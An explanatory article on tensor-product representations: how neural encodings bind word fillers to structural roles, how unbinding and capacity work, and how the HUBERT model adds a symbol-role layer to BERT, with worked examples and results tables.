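# Tensor-product representations: separating a word's content from its structural role in neural language encodings

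## Why an encoding must record both words and their positions

A tensor-product representation encodes a structured object, such as a sentence, a list or an arithmetic sum, as an array of numbers. It uses one set of vectors for the items in the object and another for the positions they occupy. The idea dates from the late 1980s, when cognitive scientists were asking how a network of simple processing units could represent a sentence. Large language models are networks of this general kind, and researchers who study their inner workings now ask the same question about them.

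### Vectors, dot products and linear maps

A neural network computes with numbers, so it must first turn a word into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector that represents a word or a sentence inside the network is its encoding. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with two numbers per word, in which "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8]. Real encodings are much longer, with between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers per vector in the seven language models studied in the paper.

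The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For "dogs" and "jump" that gives 2.0 × 0.6 + (−0.3) × 1.8 = 0.66. A dot product of zero means that the vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal. The dot product of an encoding with a well-chosen fixed vector can measure how strongly some property is present. A linear map takes many such measurements at once and collects them in a new vector. Mapping a sum gives the same result as mapping each part and then adding, so if an encoding is a sum of parts, a linear map acts on each part independently of the others. A linear probe is a simple classifier of this sort, which researchers train to read one property from a network's encodings.

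Most large language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and produce one vector per token at each layer. "Dogs jump." has three tokens, counting the period, so a model with 25 layers produces 75 vectors for it. The vectors come in the same order as the words, but each one also includes information about the tokens before it, and the vector for the final period is the first that can draw on the whole sentence. When a single vector carries information about several words, the vector itself has to record which word was where.

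### The binding problem

The obvious way to combine several words into one vector is to add their vectors, but the sum doesn't record their order. Suppose "cats" is [1.0, 0.5], "chase" is [0.4, 1.2] and "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], as before. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to [3.4, 1.4], so no later stage of the network can recover from that vector which animals are chasing which. McCoy and colleagues note that order also matters outside language, since 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P".

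Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network ties together pieces of information that belong together. The problem arises in vision as well as language. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a scene whose encoding lists red, green, apple and pear. That list fits both a red apple with a green pear and a green apple with a red pear. Frank Rosenblatt described a simple form of the problem in 1961, and neuroscientists have argued about it since the 1970s.

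Language models do use word order, though their encodings may give it less weight than a reader would. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the encodings of sentence pairs in four models. When people judge how similar two sentences are, they attend to whether the same participant performs the action. The overall similarity of the models' encodings instead followed syntax and changed little when the doer and receiver were swapped. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, did capture the difference robustly. Overall similarity can miss such differences, because a swap could alter only a small part of a long vector and still give the network enough information to use.

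### The linear representation hypothesis

Much current work on language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes each concept as a direction in its activation space and adds the directions together. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the encoding as x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is the vector of one feature and each a is that feature's strength. If the feature vectors are close to orthogonal and only a few features are active at a time, the dot product of x with v₁ is approximately a₁.

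A good deal of evidence supports the linear representation hypothesis. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and strengthening it pushed the model's answers towards the bridge. But the hypothesis does not hold for every feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. If the hypothesis is only about some features, it is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of data.

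If the concepts are words, the hypothesis runs into the binding problem. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, a duck perched on a capybara gets the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck. But the hypothesis doesn't specify what counts as a concept, so the example doesn't quite refute it. The choice of concepts can matter a lot. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when distinguishing the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. The concepts that a language model adds up may therefore be words in positions rather than words alone.

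### One vector for every pair

Under that proposal, "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object" are separate concepts with unrelated vectors. The encoding of "cats chase dogs" is the sum of the vectors for cats-as-subject, chase-as-verb and dogs-as-object. "Dogs chase cats" has a different sum, so the encoding now distinguishes the two sentences.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 20 positions, a network that uses a different vector for each word in each position needs 50,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 vectors. If words and positions had separate vectors, it would need 50,000 + 20 = 50,020. Twenty positions is a low estimate for natural language. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, call the number of concepts needed to cover every word in every syntactic slot "hopelessly large".

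It is less obvious why a large number of features should be unworkable, and lack of room is probably not the main reason. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a layer can store far more features than it has neurons, even if a linear probe must be able to read each one. When at most k features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough for m features. Going from 50,020 features to a million raises log m by only about 28%, and k stays the same, since a sentence of 20 words activates 20 pairs in either case. The proof doesn't show that training will find such an encoding, but it makes storage a weak objection to the pair-by-pair scheme.

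A stronger objection to giving each word-position pair its own unrelated vector is that it makes learning harder. If the vectors for dogs-as-subject and dogs-as-object have nothing in common, whatever the network learns about dogs from one is no help with the other. A pair that never appears in training has no usable vector. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, adding a twenty-first position means learning 50,000 new vectors, while a scheme with separate position vectors would need only one. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), Smolensky made similar criticisms of networks that gave each element in each position its own processing unit. They had a rigid limit on length and did not give similar sequences similar encodings.

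The smaller count of 50,020 is enough only if the network can combine a word's vector and a position's vector into a vector for that particular pairing, an operation called binding. Adding the word and position vectors doesn't record which word fills which position, because cats + subject + chase + verb + dogs + object is the same total for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Wattenberg and Viégas describe one version of binding, in which each position has its own matrix and the network multiplies a word's vector by that matrix before adding. Another version is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other.

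With binding, the encoding is still a sum of pair vectors, as in the pair-by-pair scheme. But the pair vectors now have parts in common, so dogs-as-subject resembles dogs-as-object in a predictable way.

### Fillers and roles

A piece of content placed in a structure is called a filler, and the position it occupies is called its role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. In the list 5, 2, 4, the fillers are the digits and the roles are first, second and third. In the fraction 3/7, 3 has the role of numerator and 7 has the role of denominator. Swapping their roles gives 7/3, which has the same fillers but a different value.

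Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, formalizes this with role decompositions. A role decomposition consists of a set of fillers, a set of roles and, for each filler f and role r, the statement "f fills r", which is true or false of any given structure. For example, the string "aba" becomes three bindings, with a in position 1, b in position 2 and a in position 3. Because each binding includes its position, the bindings can be combined by addition, even though addition ignores order.

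Analysts have to choose the roles, and some choices lose information. Smolensky shows that if they define a letter's role by its immediate neighbours instead of its place in the string, "aaa" and "aaaa" yield the same set of bindings: an a at the left edge, an a between two others, and an a at the right edge. No encoding of that set could tell the two strings apart.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, proposed tensor-product binding in these two papers as a general solution to the binding problem. He was also replying to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks could not adequately represent structured thought.

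### Four promises that can fail

If an encoding is made of separate fillers and roles, we should be able to read out the filler of each role. One fixed linear map should return the subject of any sentence, whatever its verb and object, and a different map should return the object. We can test this by applying each map to sentences that weren't used to construct it. Success shows that the encoding contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues insist on this distinction because a probe can detect information that has no influence on the output.

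If a sentence's encoding is a sum of bindings, each pairing a word with its position, an experimenter can subtract one binding's vector and add another's, and the network should respond as though it had read a different sentence. McCoy and colleagues take the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and move "clever" from the subject's adjective position to the object's. The network should then respond as though it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". If the output doesn't change, or if the edit disturbs the rest of the sentence, that is evidence against the claim that the network uses such bindings.

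Encoding words and roles separately may let a network reuse what it learns in training. "Kim" refers to the same person as subject and as object, and the subject role is the same whoever fills it. Moradshahi, Palangi and colleagues (2019), in *HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer Across NLP Tasks*, reasoned from this that roles learned on one language task should help with another, even if the topic differs. A fair test compares this network with one that carries over everything from the first task except the filler and role vectors. Otherwise, any gain might come from the extra training alone.

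Last, the encoding should extend to new pairs of filler and role, which may be new to the network or only to an analyst's model of it. An analyst can estimate filler and role vectors from a network's encodings while leaving out, say, every list with C in third place, and then check whether the vectors for "C" and "third", once combined, predict the encodings of the missing lists. McCoy and colleagues ran tests of this kind, but the network had been trained on lists with C in third place, so the pair was new only to the analyst's model. A good result on this test does not show whether the network can handle a pair absent from its own training, which is a question about the network's behaviour.

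### Built in or learned

Engineers can force a network to use such encodings. Moradshahi and colleagues built HUBERT by adding a layer to BERT, a language model from 2018. The layer must express each token as a filler bound to a role, so researchers don't need to search the network for this form. It is uncertain whether the form helps, and whether the fillers end up holding meaning and the roles grammar, as the designers hoped.

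An ordinary network has no such layer, but it might still learn encodings of this form during training, because keeping track of which word is in which position helps with the tasks. In 1990, Smolensky thought the learning methods of the day were too weak for this. He added that if networks ever did learn to represent language, somebody would still have to explain how the representation worked.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, looked for learned tensor-product representations in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. Some networks trained to reproduce lists of digits had encodings very close to this form. Four sentence encoders of the period did not, and a bag of words, which ignores order, was enough to approximate their encodings fairly well. The 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues extends the search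 to large language models. Its hypothesis concerns only the form of the finished encodings, and does not assume that a transformer computes tensor products to produce them.

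## How tensor-product binding works

The tensor product of two vectors f and r, written f ⊗ r, is the matrix of every product of an entry of f with an entry of r. It has one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r, so a filler vector with 300 entries and a role vector with 25 entries give a matrix of 7,500 numbers. For ordinary vectors, the tensor product is the same as the outer product in matrix algebra.

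Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the whole procedure if we ignore the verb. Let the fillers be cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1), and let the roles be subject = (1, 0) and object = (0.6, 0.8). Binding cats to subject gives a matrix in which each row is the role vector scaled by one entry of the filler. The first row is 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0), and the second is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0).

Smolensky defines the tensor-product representation (TPR) of a structure as the sum of the matrices for its filler-role pairs:

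T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ

For the two sentences about cats and dogs, the sums come out as follows.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| dogs ⊗ object | (1.8, 2.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| **"Cats chase dogs"** | **(2.8, 2.4)** | **(2.6, 0.8)** |
| dogs ⊗ subject | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cats ⊗ object | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| **"Dogs chase cats"** | **(3.6, 0.8)** | **(2.2, 1.6)** |

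Swapping the nouns changes all four entries.

If the role vector for object were (0, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" would have the vector for cats as its first column and the vector for dogs as its second. Many early networks stored structures this way, with a separate block of units for each position. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven blocks of input units, one for each letter in a seven-letter window. Smolensky showed that nearly all the earlier schemes for structured data were special cases of the TPR. In the general case, roles can overlap, so every unit can help represent every position.

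### Recovering a filler

Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role from T. To recover the subject, it uses a vector u whose dot product is 1 with subject and 0 with object. Multiplying a bound pair f ⊗ r by u gives f times r · u, so cats ⊗ subject contributes cats × 1 and dogs ⊗ object contributes dogs × 0.

The vector (1, −0.75) meets both conditions, since 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0. Its dot products with the two rows of T are 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 and 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, which give (1, 2), the vector for cats. The unbinding vector for the object is (0, 1.25), which gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. Both unbinding vectors depend only on the roles, so they work for any pair of nouns. For example, multiplying the matrix for "dogs chase cats" by (1, −0.75) gives (3, 1), because dogs is now the subject.

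Unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If r₃ = r₁ + r₂, for example, any vector whose dot products with r₁ and r₂ are 0 also has a dot product of 0 with r₃, so no vector can single out r₃. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes how to find the unbinding vectors: write the role vectors as the columns of a matrix, invert it and read off the rows. For the role vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), this gives the unbinding vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25).

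The roles don't have to be orthogonal for unbinding to work, but each role can have only one filler. If two nouns both filled the subject role, unbinding would give their sum.

Exact recovery also assumes that T is free of error. The closer two role vectors are to parallel, the longer their unbinding vectors are, and long unbinding vectors magnify any error in T. The cosine between the subject and object roles is 0.6, and their unbinding vectors both have length 1.25. With a cosine of 0.99, the length would be about 7.

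The tensor product treats its two factors alike, so the same method can find a word's role. The vector (−0.2, 0.6) has a dot product of 1 with cats and 0 with dogs. Weighting the two rows of T by −0.2 and 0.6 and adding them gives (1, 0), the subject role. In "dogs chase dogs", the corresponding vector for dogs would give subject plus object, because dogs fills both roles.

Reading T takes less computation if we multiply it by the role vector itself. Multiplying by subject gives (2.8, 2.6), which is cats + 0.6 × dogs. Smolensky calls the unwanted 0.6 × dogs an intrusion. When the role vectors have length 1, as they do here, the intrusion's weight is the cosine of the angle between the two roles, so orthogonal roles produce no intrusion. This method can be good enough if the only task is to pick a word from a known list. The vector (2.8, 2.6) has a cosine of 0.94 with cats and 0.91 with dogs,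 so cats is still the closer match, though narrowly.

### More roles than dimensions

In two dimensions, at most two vectors can be linearly independent. A third role, such as verb = (0, 1), equals −0.75 × subject + 1.25 × object, so no vector can isolate the filler of verb when all three roles are in use. Reading with the role vector itself is still possible, but its accuracy depends on how large the intrusions from the other fillers are.

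The intrusions can be small if there are many dimensions, because randomly chosen vectors are then nearly orthogonal. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions averages 0, with a variance of 1/n. With 100 dimensions, a typical intrusion has about a tenth of the weight of the correct filler. Smolensky asked how many pairs T can hold before the intrusions, added up without regard to sign, match the correct filler. The number grows with the square root of n and is about 13 for 100 dimensions. He noted that this is a very conservative estimate, because intrusions have both signs and largely cancel.

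Haley and Smolensky (2020) measured the errors directly in *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme*. They drew fillers and roles at random, summed the bound pairs, read each role with its own vector, and chose the filler with the highest cosine from a vocabulary of between 2,000 and 50,000. Generally, fewer than 1% of the choices were wrong as long as the number of pairs was less than twice the number of role dimensions, and vocabulary size made little difference. Capacity in this test grows in proportion to n rather than to its square root. Besides the cancellation, it helps that reading a role only requires choosing the right word from a list, not recovering its exact vector.

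Real sentences could be harder, because common words recur and words that appear together tend to have similar vectors. Haley and Smolensky therefore encoded 49,442 sentences from Reuters news reports, using word vectors with 300 entries and role vectors with 25. The limit was again about two pairs per role dimension, or sentences of about 50 words.

Cancellation works less well when nearly every role has the same filler. Haley and Smolensky analysed a structure in which one role has filler a and all the others have filler b, so every intrusion lies along b. For n role dimensions and a large number k of pairs, they derived an upper limit of e^(−n/2k) / √(2πn/k) on the probability of reading b where a belongs. The limit is 24% when n equals k, and less than 0.1% when n is ten times k. The error rates they measured were well below the limit.

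Random roles avoid the rigid length limit of fixed slots, because each new pair makes every reading only slightly less reliable. Smolensky called this graceful saturation.

### The similarity of two bound pairs

To compare two bound pairs, lay out the entries of each matrix as one long vector and take the dot product. Each term has the form (fᵢ rⱼ)(f′ᵢ r′ⱼ), which is the same as (fᵢ f′ᵢ)(rⱼ r′ⱼ). Summing over every i and j gives

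(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′)

The similarity of two pairs is thus the similarity of their fillers multiplied by the similarity of their roles, and the same holds for cosines. In the example, cats and dogs have a cosine of 0.71, and subject and object have a cosine of 0.6. Cats-as-subject therefore has a cosine of 0.71 with dogs-as-subject, 0.6 with cats-as-object and 0.42 with dogs-as-object.

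With orthogonal roles, the same word in two different roles has a similarity of zero. If object is (0, 1), the dot product of cats-as-subject and cats-as-object is 5 × 0 = 0. The two vectors are (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 2), which have no non-zero entry in the same place. By this measure, cats-as-subject is no closer to cats-as-object than to dogs-as-object. Orthogonal roles are ideal for reading without intrusions, but they remove all overlap between a word's uses in different roles, which bears on whether the word is an independent part of the encoding.

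The pairs are still systematically related, even when their similarity is zero, because one linear map can change the role of any word. For the original roles, the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) turns subject into object and object into subject, so it can swap the roles of any two nouns. Multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" on the right by this matrix gives rows (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6), which is the matrix for "dogs chase cats".

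The similarity rule also extends to whole sentences, since the dot product of two sums is the sum of the dot products of their parts. The matrices for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have a cosine of 0.90, but unbinding recovers the subject and object of each exactly. The small effect of such swaps in Denning and colleagues' similarity measurements therefore does not rule out exact role information.

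Smolensky used the rule to work out when stored structures interfere in a simple associative memory, a network that learns to produce a particular output for each structure. If all fillers are orthogonal to each other and all roles are too, two structures interfere only when they have the same filler in the same role, and the interference grows with the number of such matches.

Because an encoding is a sum of letter-position pairs, there are some distinctions between strings that a linear map cannot make, whatever vectors are chosen. Take the two-letter strings ax, bx, ay and by. The encodings of ax and by add up to the same total as those of bx and ay, because both totals contain the same four letter-position pairs. A linear map's outputs must add up the same way, so its outputs for any three of the strings determine the fourth. It cannot give 1 for ax and by but 0 for bx and ay, so a network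 needs a nonlinear step to make that distinction.

### Linearly transformed TPRs

Nothing in ordinary training pushes a network's activations into a neat grid of products. In their 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues therefore look for a linearly transformed TPR. They flatten the summed matrix into a vector, multiply it by a matrix W and add a constant vector b:

encoding = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ) + b

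Multiplying by W can stretch, rotate and resize the vector, and adding b shifts it. If W never maps two different TPRs to the same encoding, unbinding is still exact after subtracting b, reversing the effect of W and multiplying by the unbinding vector as before. The similarity rule, however, applies to the TPR before the transformation, and W can make the final encodings more or less alike than the rule predicts.

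The transformation W makes a large difference in practice. In a 2018 study of recurrent networks, McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to a network that reverses lists of up to six digits. They replaced the network's own encodings with the fitted ones and counted how often the network still gave the right answer, a measure they call substitution accuracy. Without W, accuracy never exceeded 0.1%. With W, it reached 99% when filler vectors had ten dimensions and role vectors had six. Adding more role dimensions didn't help, and with five, accuracy dropped to 67%. Six is also the smallest number of dimensions in which six positions can have linearly independent vectors.

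But W also makes it impossible to determine the filler and role vectors uniquely. If an analyst multiplies every filler vector by an invertible matrix A and every role vector by an invertible matrix B, the same linear map, A ⊗ B, transforms every bound pair. Replacing W with W(A ⊗ B)⁻¹ cancels this change, so the predicted encodings stay the same.

In the running example, B could change the object vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) and leave the subject vector as it is. The TPR of "cats chase dogs" then has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), and a suitable W turns these back into (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8). The two descriptions fit equally well, even though subject and object have a cosine of 0.6 in one and 0 in the other. An analyst therefore can't tell from the fitted vectors alone whether a network's roles are orthogonal, or whether its vector for "cats" is closer to "dogs" than to "cars". It is safer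 to look for linear independence, because no invertible change can create or destroy it.

The constant b also leaves some freedom in the choice of fillers. If every sentence fills the same set of roles, adding one fixed vector to all the fillers shifts every encoding by the same amount, and changing b can cancel that shift.

Smolensky observed in 1990 that linear maps connect slot-like encodings with fully distributed ones. If every unit in a network computes only a weighted sum, the choice between the two encodings makes almost no difference to the network's behaviour, although the two versions respond differently to damage and can differ in what they learn. The encodings are no longer equivalent once the network has nonlinear units.

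### Trees and nested structures

A filler can also be a whole clause. In "the vet knows that cats chase dogs", the object of "knows" is the clause "cats chase dogs". Binding the matrix for that clause to the object role of "knows" multiplies each of the matrix's four entries by both entries of the object role's vector. The result is a third-order tensor, an array with three indices, with eight numbers in it. With two-entry roles, each further level of nesting doubles the size.

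The same thing happens with binary trees, in which every branching point has a left and a right branch. A word's role is its path from the top of the tree, such as left then right, and its role vector is the tensor product of the vectors for those steps. If the vectors for left and right have two entries each, a path of d steps has a role vector with 2ᵈ entries. With 300-entry word vectors, the words at depth 10 alone need 300 × 1,024 = 307,200 numbers. Arrays for different depths have different sizes and can't be added together, so the encoding needs a separate block for each depth.

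In return for using all this space, a network can manipulate trees with linear maps. Smolensky constructed a map that extracts the left branch of a tree, whatever its contents. This map deletes the first step from every path that starts with left and sends every path that starts with right to zero. Another map extracts the right branch, and a third linear operation joins two trees into one. A network could use these maps to take a large structure apart in one step, without processing its words one at a time.

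Smolensky and colleagues applied repeated binding to simple facts. They encode "John is at the office at time 2" as the tensor product of four vectors, one each for the relation, John, the office and the time. The encodings of many facts can be added together. To find where John was at time 2, one multiplies the sum by the vectors for the relation, John and the time, which gives the vector for the office. If each vector has 20 entries, the encoding has 20⁴ = 160,000.

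The number of possible positions is far larger for the parse trees that linguists draw, because their nodes can have more than two branches. In the collection that Haley and Smolensky used, one node had 98 branches and the deepest tree had 43 levels, which allows about 4 × 10⁸⁵ positions. Any actual tree occupies only a tiny fraction of them. Haley and Smolensky therefore gave up on independent roles and used a cryptographic hash function to turn each path into a random-looking vector. The function gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs, but it always gives the same output for the same input, so the role vectors don't need to be stored.

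Fillers with 150 entries and roles with 200 were enough to reconstruct trees of up to about 150 nodes with less than 1% error. The whole encoding had 30,000 numbers, whereas exact unbinding would have required about 8.6 × 10⁵⁷. The limit for trees was between 0.69 and 1 pairs per role dimension, compared with about 2 for sentences, because one mistake about where a branch ends can remove or add a whole section of the tree. Smolensky's linear maps for extracting branches also don't work with hashing, because no single matrix can send each of so many unrelated role vectors in 200 dimensions to its new position.

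### Smaller binding operations

Another way to save space is to change the binding operation. When a filler and a role have n entries each, their tensor product has n² entries, but several schemes from the 1990s bind them into a vector with only n. Researchers group these schemes with TPRs under the name vector symbolic architectures.

The simplest such operation is elementwise multiplication, which multiplies the first entry of the filler by the first entry of the role, the second by the second, and so on. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations use circular convolution, in which each entry of the result is a sum of n products:

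cₖ = f₀rₖ + f₁rₖ₋₁ + … + fₙ₋₁rₖ₋ₙ₊₁

The indices wrap around, so that r₋₁ means the last entry of r.

We can compute both from the matrix for "cats chase dogs", which has rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8). Elementwise multiplication keeps only the diagonal, (2.8, 0.8). Circular convolution adds the diagonal entries to get 2.8 + 0.8 = 3.6 and the remaining entries to get 2.4 + 2.6 = 5.0. Selecting and adding entries are linear operations, so in each case some W turns the TPR into the smaller encoding, which makes the smaller schemes special cases of a linearly transformed TPR. According to McCoy and colleagues, the same is true of all the major vector symbolic architectures, given suitable fillers, roles and W, but Haley and Smolensky add that some schemes also pass each entry through a nonlinear function.

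The smaller schemes are inexact, even though they are special cases, because the W that produces them reduces n² numbers to n, which generally can't be reversed. Two arbitrary fillers with two entries each contain four numbers, and no method can recover four arbitrary numbers from two. In the example, multiplying cats elementwise by subject = (1, 0) deletes the second entry of cats.

One way to avoid such losses is to use roles whose entries are all 1 or −1, since multiplying a filler elementwise by the same role twice restores it. But each of the other pairs in the sum still adds noise as large as a filler. In a TPR with random roles in n dimensions, the noise from each pair is smaller by a factor of about √n. The smaller schemes therefore rely on long vectors and on finding the closest match in a list of known fillers.

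A major attraction of these encodings is that they stay the same size when structures are nested. But both operations give the same result when the two factors are swapped, so "the left branch of the right branch" gets the same role vector as "the right branch of the left branch". Designers can avoid this by shuffling the entries of one factor before binding. The tensor product distinguishes the two paths without shuffling.

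In an appendix to the 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues compared the three operations on the network that reverses lists of digits. A right-to-left role is a digit's position counted from the end of the list, and a bidirectional role is its position counted from both ends.

| Binding operation | Entries per filler and role | Accuracy, right-to-left roles | Accuracy, bidirectional roles | Parameters |
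|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | 20 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 24,000 |
| Tensor product | 60 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 217,000 |
| Circular convolution | 20 | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1,500 |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 96.4% | 6.6% | 4,600 |
| Elementwise product | 20 | 61.7% | 38.6% | 1,500 |
| Elementwise product | 60 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 4,600 |

The elementwise product of 60-entry vectors did as well as the tensor product of 20-entry vectors, with about a fifth of the parameters. Nearly all of the difference in parameters comes from W, which takes 400 numbers (20 × 20) as input for the tensor product but only 60 for the elementwise product.

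Circular convolution probably failed with bidirectional roles because of the fitting procedure. A bidirectional scheme can match a right-to-left one by giving the same vector to all roles at the same distance from the end, so a solution with about 96% accuracy must have existed. The experiment covers only one small network and one task, and McCoy and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

With enough entries, the elementwise product can reproduce the tensor product exactly, so its success is not very surprising. Repeating each entry of cats gives (1, 1, 2, 2), and repeating the whole subject vector gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Their elementwise product is (1, 0, 2, 0), which is cats ⊗ subject laid out as a vector. Likewise, 60 entries can hold the full tensor product of a ten-entry filler and a six-entry role, the sizes that gave 99% accuracy on this network. A close fit is therefore evidence that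 a network adds up multiplicative bindings of fillers and roles, but it doesn't show which binding operation the network uses.

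## HUBERT: splitting BERT's word encodings into symbol and role

HUBERT builds on BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, so each token's vector can depend on the whole sentence. To apply BERT to a task such as judging whether a review is positive, researchers added a small classifier and fine-tuned the whole network, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples. Each task needed its own fine-tuned copy.

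Researchers had tried to share learning between tasks by fine-tuning one copy of BERT on two tasks in turn. The results were mixed, and training on the first task often made the model worse at the second. Moradshahi and colleagues suspected that BERT's vectors tangle the content of particular texts with grammar shared by all tasks. They built HUBERT ("HUBERT Untangles BERT") to separate the two, and revised their paper on it in 2021.

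### The added layer

For each token, BERT's final layer produces a vector of 768 numbers. HUBERT passes these vectors to two branches. Each branch is a separate transformer layer, so it can also use information from the surrounding tokens. One branch selects the token's symbol (the paper's term for a filler), and the other selects its role.

The branches choose from two lists, one of 50 symbol vectors and one of 35 role vectors, with 32 entries per vector. The lists are the same for every token, and the network learns them during fine-tuning. Each branch scores every vector on its list, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If h_S and h_R are the outputs of the two branches, the weights are

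a_S = softmax(W_S h_S / T) and a_R = softmax(W_R h_R / T)

where W_S and W_R are learned matrices. The token's symbol vector s is the weighted average of the 50 symbol vectors, and its role vector r is the weighted average of the 35 role vectors. The new encoding of the token is the outer product s ⊗ r, which has 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. An earlier question-answering model inspired these selectors.

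The temperature, T, controls how close the weights come to an all-or-nothing choice. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.25, the top score gets a weight of 0.98. A low temperature fits the idea that a word in a sentence has one meaning and one grammatical role. But if every choice were all-or-nothing, the layer could produce only 50 × 35 = 1,750 different encodings, far fewer than there are words. To tell more words apart, the network has to use the proportions of the mixture. A symbol in HUBERT is therefore more like a component shared by many words than a filler such as "cats".

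Moradshahi and colleagues also built a version whose branches are LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and each branch also receives the previous token's symbol-role binding. The transfer experiments use the transformer branches because they combined better with BERT in early trials.

### What makes one factor the role

The tensor product treats its two factors alike, so if the symbol and role lists had the same length and training, a network could just as well put grammar in the symbols and meaning in the roles. HUBERT treats the two lists differently in two ways.

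HUBERT has fewer roles than symbols, so each role is used more often on average, which should favor roles that hold more general information. This pressure is mild, since with 35 roles and 50 symbols, the average role is used only about 1.4 times as often as the average symbol.

The other difference is a penalty that applies only to the roles. If R is the matrix whose columns are the role vectors, training adds this term to the quantity it minimizes:

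λ(‖RRᵀ − I‖² + ‖RᵀR − I‖²)

The entries of RᵀR are the dot products between role vectors. The penalty grows when a role vector's length differs from 1 or when two role vectors are not orthogonal. It does not apply to symbols because words with similar meanings should be able to have similar vectors.

Moradshahi and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that exact unbinding requires linearly independent roles. But 35 vectors with 32 entries each cannot all be linearly independent, so the expression in brackets can never fall below 3, one for each missing dimension. This matters little in practice, because the roles can still be close to orthogonal at that minimum, with a typical cosine of about 0.05.

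HUBERT keeps the token encodings side by side instead of adding up the bindings, and the classifier takes a compressed version of the whole row as input. Each token's place in the row already gives its position in the sentence, and each matrix contains only one binding, so there is no sum to take apart and HUBERT never unbinds anything. Moradshahi and colleagues also tried averaging the token encodings, which is closer to a TPR's sum, but the classifier did better with the full row.

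The version of HUBERT that produced the published results has another transformer layer on top of the bindings, and that layer can mix symbols and roles again. HUBERT therefore tests only whether it helps to force each token's vector through a product of two learned parts, which is a narrower idea than the full theory of TPRs.

### The tasks

Moradshahi and colleagues ran their tests on five of the nine language tasks in GLUE, a 2018 collection, and on a separate inference task called SNLI.

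| Task | Question | Training examples | Development examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| SNLI | Same question as MNLI | 549,000 | 9,800 |
| QNLI | Does a passage contain the answer to a question? | 108,000 | 5,700 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask for the same information? | 364,000 | 40,000 |
| RTE | Does one passage imply another? | 2,500 | 276 |
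| SST | Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | 872 |

Moradshahi and colleagues left out one GLUE task because it requires predicting a number instead of a category, and three others partly because scores varied by as much as 5 points between runs. One of those three, CoLA, involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They argue that such a task would benefit little from the others. But if HUBERT's roles encode general grammar, those roles should be most useful on CoLA.

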